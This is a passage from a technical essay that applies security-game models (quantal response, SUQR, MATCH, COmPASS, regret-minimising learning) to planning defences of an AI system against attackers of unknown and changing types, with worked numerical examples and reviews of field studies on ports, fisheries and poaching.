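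Another problem for the defender of an AI system is that it can count only the attacks it recognises. Suppose type 2 makes 90% of attacks, and the company notices every attempt on A but only one in five on B. Type 2 will then appear to make 64% of attacks, just below the two-thirds threshold, so the company will keep the worst-case plan and lose an extra 0.70 per attack.

Learning is much harder if the payoffs are unknown too. Bollini and colleagues study this case by measuring regret, which is how much worse a learning defender does in total than the best fixed strategy in hindsight. They prove that if the defender sees only which action each attacker took, regret can grow exponentially with the number of bits needed to write down the payoffs. With 32 bits it can be on the order of 2^64, so in the worst case the defender would never learn anything useful. If the defender also finds out each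 attacker's type after the attack, regret grows only with about the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. An AI company would therefore gain a lot from investigating who was behind an attack, as OpenAI does for its misuse reports, even after banning the account.

The loss from a wrong prior depends on the direction of the error. The table gives the expected loss per attack in the two-type example.

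| True share of type 2 | Coverage of A is 2/3 | Coverage of A is just above 1/6 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 1.33 | 0.63 |
| 67% | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.83 |
| 0% | 1.33 | 3.33 |

A defender who believes the share is 90% can be wrong by more than 20 percentage points before the worst-case plan would have been better. Beyond that, every further 10 points of error adds 0.3 to the expected loss per attack, which can reach 3.33.

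Because the loss changes linearly with the share, a defender who is unsure of the share and cares only about the average loss can plan for the expected share. If 60% and 90% seem equally likely, the defender should plan for 75%, where the lower coverage of A is better and the expected loss is 1.08. But if the share turns out to be 60%, the loss will be 1.53, and a defender who can't accept that should keep the worst-case plan.

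## Attackers who make mistakes

In the Bayesian game, attackers can have different goals, but each still picks the best attack available, however small its advantage. The best plan in the two-type example covers target A just over one-sixth of the time, so that a type 2 attacker very slightly prefers B, and it depends on every type 2 attacker noticing the difference. Real attackers are less exact. In Gray Swan's prompt injection arena, participants could read the agent's response before submitting an attack, but 87% of the attacks they submitted still failed.

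A defender can allow for attackers' mistakes by modelling how people make them, or by limiting the damage from any mistake without trying to predict it.

### Quantal response

The usual model of mistakes is quantal response, a choice rule in which attackers choose better options more often but not always. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, write the probability that an attacker chooses target t as

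q_t = exp(λ · U_a(t)) / Σ_s exp(λ · U_a(s))

Here U_a(t) is the attacker's expected payoff from target t, and the sum runs over all targets. When the rationality parameter λ is 0, the attacker is equally likely to choose any target, and as λ grows the choice approaches a best response. For positive λ, mistakes that lose more payoff are less likely. If one target is worth 1 point more than another, the attacker is e^λ times as likely to choose it, which is 1.6 times at λ = 0.5, 2.7 times at λ = 1 and about 150 times at λ = 5.

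The value of λ depends on the units of the payoffs, because the formula multiplies λ by the payoffs. If an attacker's λ is 1 when payoffs are in dollars, it is 0.01 when payoffs are in cents. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) cites estimates that people's λ is between 4 and 16 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. To describe users who value an AI system's answer at about half a US cent, the paper converts this range to between 800 and 3,200. Comparing values of λ from different games requires a similar conversion.

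### Noise in the two-type example

Suppose both types follow quantal response with λ = 1, and type 2 still makes 90% of attacks. If the coverage of A is 1/6, type 1 expects 10/3 from A and 1/3 from B, so it attacks A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(1/3 − 10/3)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−3)) ≈ 0.95

Type 2 expects 5/6 from either target and so attacks A half the time. The share of all attacks that go to A is then

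0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.545

An attack on A costs the defender 10/3 on average and an attack on B costs 1/3, so the expected loss is

0.545 × 10/3 + 0.455 × 1/3 ≈ 1.97

Covering A slightly more than 1/6 of the time makes almost no difference, because a noisy attacker hardly responds to a very small advantage. The table gives the same calculation for two other plans.

| Coverage of A | Type 1 attacks A | Type 2 attacks A | Share of all attacks on A | Loss from an attack on A | Loss from an attack on B | Expected loss |
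|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 95% | 50% | 55% | 3.33 | 0.33 | 1.97 |
| 0.48 | 75% | 13% | 19% | 2.08 | 0.96 | 1.18 |
| 2/3 | 50% | 5% | 9% | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

The plan with coverage of 1/6 loses more than three times the 0.63 that the defender expected from perfect attackers. The worst-case plan still loses 1.33, because its loss doesn't depend on which target attackers choose. Coverage of about 0.48 is best at this λ. Compared with the 1/6 plan, it loses 0.44 more if attackers choose perfectly (1.07 instead of 0.63), but 0.79 less if they are noisy.

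A defender who knows each attacker type's payoffs can therefore still do better than the worst-case plan when attackers make mistakes, but the gain here is only 0.15 per attack, compared with 0.70 against perfect attackers.

### Experiments with people

Yang and colleagues tested whether this kind of planning works against people. They built an online game based on Los Angeles airport, in which a player chooses one of eight gates to attack. Guards protect three gates, drawn at random without the player knowing which. The player sees the chance that each gate has a guard, the reward for finding it unguarded and the penalty for getting caught. In one game, gate 1 had a guard with probability 0.59, a reward of 8 and a penalty of 3, so attacking it was worth about 1.5 on average.

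The researchers first estimated λ at 0.55 from people's choices in 35 versions of the game. Data from an earlier experiment gave 0.76. They then recruited new players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and tested ten defence plans on each of seven sets of payoffs. Between 80 and 91 people played each version. Players earned or lost a cent per point and weren't told how they had done until the end.

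In six of the seven sets, all the plans based on quantal response did significantly better for the defender than a plan that assumed a perfect attacker. They also beat the worst-case plan in all seven. In these games, then, preparing for the worst possible choice left the defender worse off, because people avoided bad targets much of the time.

About two-thirds of players didn't choose the gate with the highest expected payoff. Quantal response still treats that gate as the most likely choice, so it predicted a single person's choice no better than assuming that everyone picks it. It was better at predicting how a group of players would spread over the eight gates, which the defender needs to calculate an average loss.

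The model also left out a pattern in people's mistakes, their preference for gates with few guards. Yang and colleagues adjusted the formula to make the least protected gate more attractive, then compared the original and adjusted models' plans in another experiment with 80 people. In two sets of payoffs where that gate mattered a lot to the defender, more than 10% of players chose it under the original plan, but none did under the adjusted plan, which gave it more protection.

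### Weighing visible features

Subjective utility quantal response, or SUQR, takes this observation further. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, replace the attacker's expected payoff with a weighted sum of what the attacker can see:

Û_a(t) = w_1 · x_t + w_2 · R_t + w_3 · P_t

Here x_t is the coverage of target t, R_t is the reward for a successful attack and P_t is the penalty for getting caught, written as a negative number. The attacker chooses each target with the probability given by the quantal response formula, with Û_a in place of U_a. λ is fixed at 1 because the weights already set how sharply people respond.

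Nguyen and colleagues estimated SUQR's weights from 33 people's choices in ten games, and got −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty. With these weights, raising a target's coverage by 10 percentage points cuts the odds of an attacker choosing it over another target by about 63%. The target's reward would have to rise by about 2.7 points to offset this. SUQR gives coverage the same weight for small and large prizes, whereas in an expected payoff coverage matters more when there is more to win or lose. A fixed weight makes little sense as a calculation, but it may be how people simplify a choice among eight gates.

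The new formula, SUQR, predicted people's choices much better, but it still failed in about half the cases. Across 100 other sets of payoffs, a statistical test found its predictions consistent with the observed choices in 51% of cases, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested experts, all current or former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit. On average, 27 of them played each game. Their fitted λ was 0.91, against 0.77 for online workers playing the same games, so they chose somewhat more precisely but were still far from perfect. Although the SUQR plan's weights came from online workers, it beat the perfect-attacker plan in all 22 sets of payoffs, 19 times by a statistically significant margin. This is some evidence that a model of mistakes can carry over from one group to another, at least when both play the same game.

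### Limiting the damage without a model

A defender who doesn't trust any model of mistakes can instead limit what each mistake costs. Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, proposed a method called MATCH in 2012. If the attacker's best target is t* and the attacker chooses t instead, MATCH requires

U_d(t*) − U_d(t) ≤ β · (U_a(t*) − U_a(t))

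The left side is how much the defender loses when the attacker changes target, and the right side is how much the attacker gives up, multiplied by a number β that the defender chooses. With β = 1, an attacker who gives up 1 point by choosing badly can make the defender lose at most 1 extra point. So if a target is nearly as good for the attacker as their best target, an attack on it can be at most slightly worse for the defender than an attack on the best target, and it may be better.

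If every attacker in the two-type example were type 2, this rule would give a coverage of A of

x = (4 + β) / (6 + 6β)

When β is 0, this coverage is 2/3, the worst-case plan. As β grows, it falls towards 1/6, the plan for a perfect type 2 attacker. With β = 1, it is 5/12, or about 0.42. Against the noisy mixture of both types, a defender with that coverage would lose about 1.20 per attack, close to the best possible 1.18, without having estimated λ.

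Pita and colleagues compared MATCH, with β = 1, to quantal response planning in experiments with 363 people who played 8,823 games. MATCH did significantly better on 42 of 100 new sets of payoffs and quantal response on 6, with no significant difference on the other 52. One reason MATCH did better was that the quantal response predictions didn't fit what people did in 83 of the 100 sets.

To check whether a better estimate of λ would help, Pita and colleagues took 15 of the sets that MATCH had won and estimated λ separately for each. The values ranged from 0.01, which means almost random choice, to 1.39. In a new experiment with these values, MATCH still did significantly better in 8 sets, and quantal response did significantly better in none. Evidently, λ isn't a fixed human trait that a defender can measure once and reuse.

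MATCH did less well against SUQR. Among online workers, Nguyen and colleagues found the SUQR plan significantly better in 13 of 22 sets of payoffs and MATCH in only one. Among the intelligence experts, SUQR led 6 to 3. Its lead also shrank to 8 to 3 when the game grew from 8 gates to 24, but recovered to 11 to 1 after the researchers re-estimated the weights from the larger game. A model of mistakes is therefore worth having when data exist from the same kind of attacker and the same kind of choice. Without such data, MATCH is a reasonable alternative.

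### Quantal response in Boston

The Coast Guard's PROTECT system, in use in Boston since 2011, was the first deployed system to model the attacker with quantal response. Shieh and colleagues had no record of terrorist attacks on the port to estimate λ from, so they asked Coast Guard experts. The experts ruled out an attacker who chooses targets at random and one who always chooses the best target. With Boston's payoffs, an attacker with λ = 4 already concentrates on a single target, and the discussions led to a range from 0.5 to 4. The researchers picked 1.5 because planning for that value gave the best average result across the range.

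In simulations, this plan did better than one for a perfect attacker at every λ tested, even when patrols didn't deliver exactly the planned coverage, as happens when a crew has to leave for another task. Under a plan for a perfect attacker, an attack on any of several targets would be equally bad for the defender, so a lapse at any of them makes things worse. The simulated attackers followed the quantal response formula, though, so these results don't establish that terrorists do. The mock attackers who judged that deterrence in Boston had improved were comparing PROTECT with the older patrols, so their judgment doesn't separate the effect of λ from the effect of randomising.

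### Why ties matter

A defender's plan for a perfect attacker can fail even when attackers are almost perfect. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a game where a defender places decoys on a computer network with 8 or 16 devices. The attacker knows how likely each device is to have a decoy and picks one device to attack. The network's weaknesses come from a public database of real software vulnerabilities, but the attackers are simulated.

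In a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender commits to the mixed strategy that maximizes its expected payoff against an attacker who follows quantal response. The attacker's response changes smoothly with the defender's strategy, so a best commitment always exists without a rule for breaking ties.

Rahman and colleagues prove that, as λ goes to infinity, the defender's payoff in this equilibrium approaches its payoff in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The proof requires that the defender can get arbitrarily close to the strong Stackelberg payoff with a commitment to which the attacker has only one best response. If that response is better than every other by at least η > 0, the attacker chooses each other target with probability at most e^(−λη), which goes to zero as λ grows.

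The defender's payoff doesn't move steadily towards this limit. In the 8-device game, it was −47.34 at λ = 0.1 and fell to its lowest value, −51.19, at λ = 0.5. By λ = 500, it had risen to within 0.02 of the strong Stackelberg payoff of −48.94. The defender did worst against moderately error-prone attackers because nearly random attackers waste many attacks, and the defender can steer very precise ones towards the targets it prefers.

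The defender's payoff from the strong Stackelberg plan doesn't approach the predicted payoff as λ grows, because the plan assumes that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favor. To find the plan, the defender raises protection on attractive targets until they are no better for the attacker than others, which leaves several targets exactly equal. A quantal response attacker chooses among equal targets with equal probability, however large λ is.

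In one version of the 16-device game, five targets were tied, and the plan's actual payoff was about half a point below the predicted −76.92. In another version, which used an older scoring system for vulnerabilities, nine targets were tied, and the actual payoff was about −80 instead of the predicted −63.1. The two-type example has the same problem, as the table of expected losses shows.

| λ | Coverage just above 1/6 | Coverage 0.48 | Coverage 2/3 | Best coverage | Loss with best coverage |
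|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.83 | 1.52 | 1.33 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.26 | 1.89 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.97 | 1.18 | 1.33 | 0.48 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 1.98 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| Perfect choice | 0.63 | 1.07 | 1.33 | Just above 1/6 | 0.63 |

The low-coverage plan gets slightly worse as attackers become more precise, then improves suddenly when they are perfectly precise. The usual remedy for a tie is to make the defender's preferred target slightly better for the attacker, but a noisy attacker needs a noticeable difference. For 95% of type 2 attackers to choose B, it must be better than A by about 2.9/λ, which takes a coverage of 0.66 at λ = 1 and 0.22 at λ = 10. The worst adversary is again a confused one, with a λ of about 0.26, against whom the defender can do no better than the worst-case plan.

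Rahman and colleagues then compared the two kinds of plan when the defender has the wrong λ. They combined six assumed values with six true values in each of four games, and the quantal plan did better in all 144 scenarios. It also did better in all 25 configurations of payoffs and costs that they tried, improving the defender's average payoff by 46% to 175%.

Those percentages exaggerate how much a defender would gain. They come only from the 25 configurations, and a percentage change in a payoff depends on where the scale's zero is set. In the one game for which Rahman and colleagues list all 36 combinations, the quantal plan gained 0.03 to 0.49 points on a payoff of about −77, which is less than 1%. They call these margins modest and stress their consistency. The two plans protected almost the same devices in that game, so nearly all the gain came from how attackers split ties.

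The quantal plan was also fairly robust when attackers made other kinds of mistakes. Rahman and colleagues fixed the plan for λ = 2 and tested it against 18 simulated attackers, some of which didn't follow quantal response. It beat the strong Stackelberg plan against 12, including attackers who broke ties in the way that hurt the defender most, and did about equally well against two. It lost narrowly, by 0.12 to 0.24 points, against four that usually or always picked the single target predicted in the strong Stackelberg plan.

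The implications for human attackers are less clear. Rahman and colleagues took their values of λ from experiments like those of Yang and Nguyen, where payoffs ran from about −10 to 10. But attacker payoffs in the Rahman game span roughly 150 points, so a λ of 0.5 is equivalent to about 75 when payoffs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, far above the 4 to 16 estimated for people. The "moderately confused" worst adversary would be much more precise than a typical laboratory player, and none of the 144 scenarios includes an attacker as imprecise as those players.

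### From laboratory games to AI systems

A defender of an AI system could use any of these methods, but probably not with the published numbers. Yang and colleagues warn that laboratory conditions and players differ from those in a real security problem. They suggest starting with laboratory values and adjusting them with data from actual attackers.

People who attack chatbots get more feedback than the players in these experiments did. Yang's players learned nothing about their success until the end, and Pita's learned the result after each game but then moved on to another. Someone probing a chatbot sees the reply within seconds and can try again on the same task. Their first choice may be close to random, but after 50 attempts they may have found an attack that a perfect planner would have chosen, so a single λ can't describe both stages. Most users also lose little when an attempt fails,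 whereas players in the laboratory lost money when a guard caught them, so SUQR's very large weight on coverage may not apply either.

Laboratory players also saw the coverage as a number. Users of an AI system have to infer it from a few replies, and people with little evidence may assume that protection is more even than it is. Karwowski, Mańdziuk and Żychowski (2021), in *Anchoring Theory in Sequential Stackelberg Games*, describe this bias with the formula

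q' = (1 − α) · q + α/n

where q is the true probability of one of the defender's n options, q' is what the attacker believes, and α is the strength of the bias. With α = 1/2, type 2 attackers would see a coverage of 1/6 on A as 1/3 and clearly prefer B, so this mistake would help the defender. Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2021), in *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games*, note that researchers don't agree on which model of human bias is most accurate. They trained a neural network to predict the defender's payoff from past attacks without assuming any of them, but it learned from 5,000 simulated examples per game.

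An automated attacker such as GPT-Red, which trains for a long time to find attacks that work, may be much closer to a best response than a person is, but a general language model that is simply told to attack may not be. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) reports that language models make the same kinds of mistakes as people in simple games, but that their mistakes are larger and more uniform. In rock-paper-scissors, many models made one particular kind of switch after more than 60% of their losses, while people followed a variety of patterns.

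*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) gives a more recent example from matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. At equilibrium, changing a player's own reward shouldn't affect how that player chooses. All six language models in the experiment changed how they chose anyway, and by almost the same amount, though they came from several companies.

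Quantal response treats attackers' mistakes as independent. If a thousand people attack with λ = 1, their errors partly cancel, and the defender can predict the share of attacks on each target. But a thousand automated attackers running the same model may all make the same mistake, so the defender's loss could be much higher or lower than the average. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) fits λ to language models but declines to compare the results with values estimated for humans. The fitted λ measures only how closely a model's choices follow the payoffs the researcher assumed, so it is misleading if those payoffs are wrong.

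### Mistakes or different preferences

The same difficulty arises with people. Suppose the company covers A with probability 0.48 and sees 13% of a group's attacks go to A. The group could consist of noisy type 2 attackers with λ = 1, each of whom attacks A 13% of the time. It could also be a mix of 13% type 1 and 87% type 2 attackers who never make mistakes. At this coverage, the type 1 attackers would always choose A and the type 2 attackers would always choose B. The company would see the same totals in both cases.

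The best plan differs between the two groups. At the original coverage, both cause an expected loss of about 1.11. If the company lowered the coverage of A to just above 1/6, the noisy group would send half its attacks to A, and the expected loss would rise to 1.83. The group with consistent preferences would still send only 13% of its attacks to A, and the expected loss would fall to 0.72. A company that mistook one group for the other could therefore make its defence much worse while trying to improve it.

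Bans also affect the two groups differently. Banning everyone who has attacked A would end attacks on A in the consistent group, as long as those people couldn't return. In the noisy group, it would remove people who happened to choose A, and the rest would still choose it 13% of the time. If each attacker made ten independent attempts, about 76% of the noisy group would attack A at least once, compared with 13% of the consistent group.

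A company can tell the groups apart by following the same attackers over several attempts or sometimes, as in this example, by changing the coverage. Changing the coverage fails when each attacker has fixed preferences and those preferences vary across the population in a way that fits the quantal response formula. The totals then match those of noisy attackers at every level of coverage, and only repeated choices by the same person would reveal the difference.

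The laboratory studies mostly leave this question open. Nguyen and colleagues say they modeled the population as a whole because they had too little data on each person. Some of the randomness reflected in their fitted λ may therefore come from players who were each consistent but differed from one another in how much risk they took. An AI company has longer records for its persistent users and could check whether the same account keeps returning to the same kind of request. But one operation can run a hundred accounts, and several people can share a single account, so an account that seems erratic may belong to several consistent people.

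## Populations that are unknown or changing

A Bayesian plan needs each attacker type's share of attacks, and a plan for noisy attackers needs an estimate of how noisy they are. A defender who has neither must learn from past attacks, and the attackers may change in the meantime. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in illegal fishing and poaching, where many people break the law often and leave evidence behind.

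### Illegal fishing in the Gulf of Mexico

Crews from Mexico enter US waters in small powerboats to fish illegally, and the Coast Guard detects many but not all of these incursions. *Robust Protection of Fisheries with COmPASS* (Haskell, Kar and colleagues, 2014) describes a system for planning patrols against these crews. The system divides the sea into a grid and treats each cell as a target. A cell is worth more to a crew if it holds more fish and lies closer to the crew's base. A crew that the Coast Guard catches loses its boat.

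COmPASS uses SUQR, in which an attacker weighs a target's coverage, reward and penalty. Nguyen and colleagues fitted one set of weights to everybody, but COmPASS allows each incursion its own set, ω. If the Coast Guard knew how ω varied among crews, it could choose the coverage x with the best average result:

max over x of E[ Σ_t U_d(t) · q_t(ω, x) ]

Here q_t(ω, x) is the probability that a crew with weights ω picks cell t, and the average runs over a prior for ω. Haskell and colleagues reject this approach because they have too few incursions to justify any particular prior. Correcting a wrong one would take a lot of data and time, and the calculation is slow. COmPASS instead maximises the worst case over a set of plausible weights, Ω:

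max over x of min over ω in Ω of Σ_t U_d(t) · q_t(ω, x)

To build the set, COmPASS takes each recorded incursion and finds the weights that make the crew's choice of cell most likely, given the patrols at the time. It keeps a fixed number of the most recent estimates and discards any that lie between the others. Keeping fewer estimates makes the set smaller and lets it follow changes in the population.

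The set depends on which types of attacker have appeared recently, but not on how often. In the two-type example, type 1 prefers target A and type 2 strongly prefers B. The defender loses 4 if an attack on A succeeds and 2 if an attack on B succeeds. If type 2 makes 90% of attacks, the plan with the best average result covers A just over one-sixth of the time. But if the set contains both types, an attack by type 1 is the worst case until A is covered two-thirds of the time, so the defender keeps the worst-case plan. This would be true even if type 1 made only one attack in a thousand, as long as that attack was recent enough to keep type 1 in the set.

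A single choice also reveals very little about three weights. With two targets, an attack on either one fits an attacker who always chooses that target. A set containing such an attacker for each target again leads to the worst-case plan. COmPASS can improve on that plan only if the estimates rule out some of the choices attackers could make.

Haskell and colleagues tested COmPASS in a simulation with 625 cells and real data on fish. Each round represented three months and added about 30 incursions. They compared COmPASS with a maximin plan, which is designed for the worst choice of cell and doesn't model behaviour, and with a plan that gave every crew the weights from Nguyen's laboratory experiments. COmPASS did best with 10, 30 and 50 boat hours of patrol, and the plan with identical weights did worst.

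The scoring favoured COmPASS, though, because a plan's score in each round was its expected payoff against the worst type of crew, which is very close to what COmPASS maximises. A plan could save more fish on average and still score low. The simulation is good evidence that identical weights can leave a defender exposed to unusual crews, but it doesn't show whether a defender should plan for the worst crew or the average one, because it didn't include a plan that averages over a prior.

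A boat also has to travel between cells, so the Coast Guard may not be able to produce the coverage that COmPASS recommends. *Addressing Scalability and Robustness in Security Games with Multiple Boundedly Rational Adversaries* (Brown, Haskell and Tambe, 2014) introduced MIDAS, which plans the patrol schedules themselves. MIDAS starts with a trial payoff, checks whether any coverage guarantees at least that much against every type in a finite set, and raises or lowers the payoff accordingly. To make the check manageable, it replaces SUQR's curves with short straight segments, which gives a mixed-integer linear program like the one in DOBSS. If real patrols can't produce the resulting coverage, MIDAS adds a constraint that excludes it and solves the problem again. The Coast Guard began live tests of these schedules in July 2014.

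### Estimating a whole population of poachers

*Adaptive Resource Allocation for Wildlife Protection against Illegal Poachers* (Yang, Ford and colleagues, 2014) estimates a prior. It designs patrols for Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, where poachers set wire snares and return later to collect the animals.

Yang and colleagues began with laboratory data from about 760 people who had each played 25 to 30 security games, enough to estimate SUQR weights for each person. On average, using each person's own weights gave their actual choices 1.7 times the probability that a single set of weights for everyone did, including in games left out of the fitting. So some of the apparent noise in a model of the whole population comes from differences between people. The individual weights roughly followed a normal distribution, and the researchers assumed that poachers' weights do too.

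Rangers collect two kinds of evidence about these weights. Usually they find a snare and never learn who set it. Occasionally they catch a poacher who confesses where he set his snares, which is much more informative because it reveals several choices by the same person. Yang and colleagues' method, PAWS-Learn, uses the confessions to estimate the normal distribution and draws a sample of possible poachers from it. It then adjusts the probability of each sampled poacher, within limits, so that the predicted pattern of crimes better matches the anonymous snares.

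In simulations with 50 crimes and 3 captures per round, PAWS-Learn produced better patrols than learning from crimes or captures alone, and all three ways of learning beat a maximin plan. These simulations scored patrols by their average payoff instead of their worst case. But the simulated poachers were drawn from a normal distribution, as PAWS-Learn assumes, which gave it an advantage. Brown and colleagues object that this assumption is hard to justify in practice and that estimating the distribution takes a lot of data even when the assumption holds.

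Averaging makes sense when the defender has long records of many attackers and cares about total losses. Planning for the worst case over a set is safer when the defender has records of only a few dozen incidents, or when one unusual attacker could do unacceptable harm.

### How much data learning takes

*Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Sinha, Kar and Tambe, 2015) calculates how many attacks a defender must observe to learn a model of attackers' behaviour. With that many attacks, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the learned model's expected error is within α of the lowest error any model of the same kind could achieve. For a version of SUQR with a separate constant for each target, the number of attacks grows in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of targets, so going from 10 targets to 100 takes about 20 times as much data.

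Sinha and colleagues also studied a more flexible model, which assumes only that small changes in coverage produce small changes in attackers' choices. It needs more data than SUQR, but it predicted poaching in the Ugandan park better. This suggests that SUQR's formula doesn't quite match how the poachers behave, which more data wouldn't fix.

The bounds also help explain why, in earlier work, models that predicted attacks well led to poor patrols. A model can be accurate under the patrols that produced its data but badly wrong about attacks under other patrols, which a defender must consider in order to improve. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the data must include responses to a variety of defences. A few thousand attacks spread over ten levels of coverage may be more useful than a million attacks under one level.

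Ford and Kar (2017) tested learned models in the field. They compared the predictions of 41 models on two years of data from the same park, then used their own system, INTERCEPT, to guide patrols for a month. Rangers found a poached elephant and more than a dozen snares, including a roll of elephant snares not yet set. This is encouraging, but poachers who lose their snares may go somewhere else next time. *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* criticises earlier models for ignoring how attackers adapt to their own successes and failures.

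### Learning while the attacks continue

Another approach makes no assumption about how the mix of attackers changes. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment Without Regrets*, study a defender who faces T attackers one after another. There are n targets and k attacker types, and the defender knows every type's payoffs but not which type will come next. An adversary chooses the whole sequence in advance. In each round the defender commits to a coverage plan c_t, and an attacker of type a_t sees it and plays a best response. If U_d(c, a) is the defender's payoff when type a responds to plan c, the regret is

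Σ_t U_d(c*, a_t) − E[ Σ_t U_d(c_t, a_t) ]

where c* is the best fixed plan in hindsight. The comparison is with the best plan against the attackers who came, which isn't the same as the best plan against the targets they hit. If a thousand type 2 attackers have all hit B, full coverage of B would have stopped every one of those attacks, but under that plan the same attackers would have gone to A.

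Standard learning methods can't be applied directly, because there are infinitely many plans and the payoff jumps whenever a type switches targets. Balcan and colleagues group the plans by which target each type would attack, as in the Bayesian game, and consider only the corners of the resulting regions. In the two-type example, the useful corners are a coverage of A just above 1/6 and a coverage of 2/3. Their algorithm then chooses among the corners at random, favouring those that would have done well so far.

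If the defender learns each attacker's type after the attack, regret grows at most in proportion to √(T n² k log(nk)). If it learns only which target was hit, the bound is proportional to T^(2/3) · n · k · log^(1/3)(nk). In the second case, the defender divides time into blocks and uses a few random rounds in each to try particular plans and check one target. The average regret per attack goes to zero in both cases, but much more slowly in the second. The table gives the bounds for 5 targets and 4 types, leaving out constant factors. Payoffs run from −1 to 1, so average regret can't exceed 2.

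| Number of attacks | Average regret if the defender learns the type | Average regret if it learns only the target |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.17 | 1.34 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.017 | 0.29 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0017 | 0.06 |

These are upper limits, and a defender may do much better in practice. Still, after 10,000 attacks the second bound promises almost nothing.

The defender's list of attacker types has to be complete. Balcan and colleagues prove that if attackers can be of any type, every algorithm can suffer regret of at least T/2 over T rounds. In their example, each attacker does no harm if the coverage falls within an interval. The next attacker's interval is the lower or upper half of that one, chosen by a coin toss, so the defender guesses wrong half the time. But some level of coverage lies inside all the intervals and would have prevented every loss.

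Computation is another limit, because the number of regions and the algorithm's running time can both grow exponentially. Daskalakis and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Learning in Auctions*, reduced the average regret to 2√(k/T), which doesn't depend on the number of targets. Their result requires the defender to already have a solver, such as DOBSS, that finds the best plan against any given mix of attackers.

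### When past frequencies mislead

The defender could count the types seen so far and use the plan that is best for those frequencies. This works if attackers arrive in random order, but it can fail if they arrive in certain orders. In the two-type example, the low-coverage plan is better when type 2's share is above two-thirds, and the worst-case plan is better when it's below. Suppose the defender uses the worst-case plan when the two plans are tied or it has no data, and the attackers arrive in the repeating order 2, 1, 2.

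| Attack | Type 2's share so far | Coverage of A | Type that arrives | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No data | 2/3 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 100% | Just above 1/6 | 1 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 50% | 2/3 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 67% | 2/3 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 75% | Just above 1/6 | 1 | 3.33 |
| 6 | 60% | 2/3 | 2 | 1.33 |

The defender loses 2 per attack on average, although using either plan throughout would have lost only 1.33. The frequencies are accurate, but the defender always lowers its coverage of A just before a type 1 attacker arrives. This pattern can continue forever, so more data doesn't help, and regret grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

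In *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) construct similar sequences for a game in which each attacker may hit several targets and the number of targets changes from round to round. In one sequence, two attacker types arrive in a six-round cycle, and a defender who follows past frequencies has a regret of at least 7/12 per cycle.

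The defender can solve this problem by choosing at random. If it tossed a coin to choose between the two plans before each attack in the table, it would lose 1.33 on average, because the order of attacks could no longer match its choices. Chen and colleagues add random amounts to the past counts before computing the best plan. Expected regret then grows only with √T, even if the number of attackers, their types and the number of targets each one hits all vary. They get the same rate for a defender who sees only the total number of attacks on each target, provided that the sequence is fixed in advance. They also prove that no algorithm can achieve a better rate in their game.

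The algorithm that achieves the better rate for a defender with only totals requires a lot of computation because it keeps a weight for every candidate plan. With 10 targets and 4 types, Chen and colleagues' upper limit on the number of candidates is about 700 trillion, though the actual number may be far smaller. The method for defenders who learn the types doesn't need to list every candidate. In tests with 9 targets and 3 types, its solver found the best plan in about 0.4 seconds, while checking every combination of responses took almost 10 minutes.

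Independent users are unlikely to keep arriving in the order that is worst for the defender, but one operation with many accounts could arrange that order, and could also lie about what it wants. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies attackers who accept a worse result now to mislead the defender. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) studies the same problem in security games.

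In the two-type example, suppose all the attacks come from one type 1 operation, and the defender starts with a coverage of 0.48 on A. The operation would gain 2.08 per attack from A but only 0.96 from B. If it attacks B anyway, the defender may conclude that it faces type 2 and lower the coverage of A to 1/6. The operation can then gain 3.33 per attack from A, compared with 1.33 if the defender had recognised it and raised the coverage of A to 2/3. Giving up 1.12 per attack for a while increases the operation's total gain if the defender takes long enough to notice. A casual user has no such incentive to mislead the defender, because one person's choices hardly affect the defender's estimates.

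A defender can also have low regret without keeping up with change. If the first half of the attacks comes from type 1 and the second half from type 2, the best fixed plan loses 1.33 per attack, while a defender who switched plans at the halfway point would lose only 0.83. An algorithm with zero regret could therefore do much worse than a defender with a short memory like COmPASS's.

### What attackers' mistakes reveal

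Balcan and colleagues' algorithms need to know each type's payoffs. A defender can try to infer these from attackers' choices, and it turns out that mistakes make this easier. A perfect attacker who chooses B shows that B is better than A, but not by how much. To find out, the defender has to keep changing the coverage until the attacker switches. A noisy attacker sometimes chooses A too, and how often depends on the size of the difference. Under quantal response with two targets,

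U_a(A) − U_a(B) = (1/λ) · ln(q_A / q_B)

where q_A and q_B are the shares of attacks on each target.

Suppose a defender faces only type 2 attackers with λ = 1 and knows that a blocked attack is worth nothing to them. At a coverage of 0.48, about 13.2% of attacks go to A, so A must be worth 1.88 less than B. At a coverage of 2/3, about 4.7% go to A, and the difference is 3. If a success is worth v_A on A and v_B on B, then

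0.52 · v_A − 0.48 · v_B = −1.88

0.33 · v_A − 0.67 · v_B = −3

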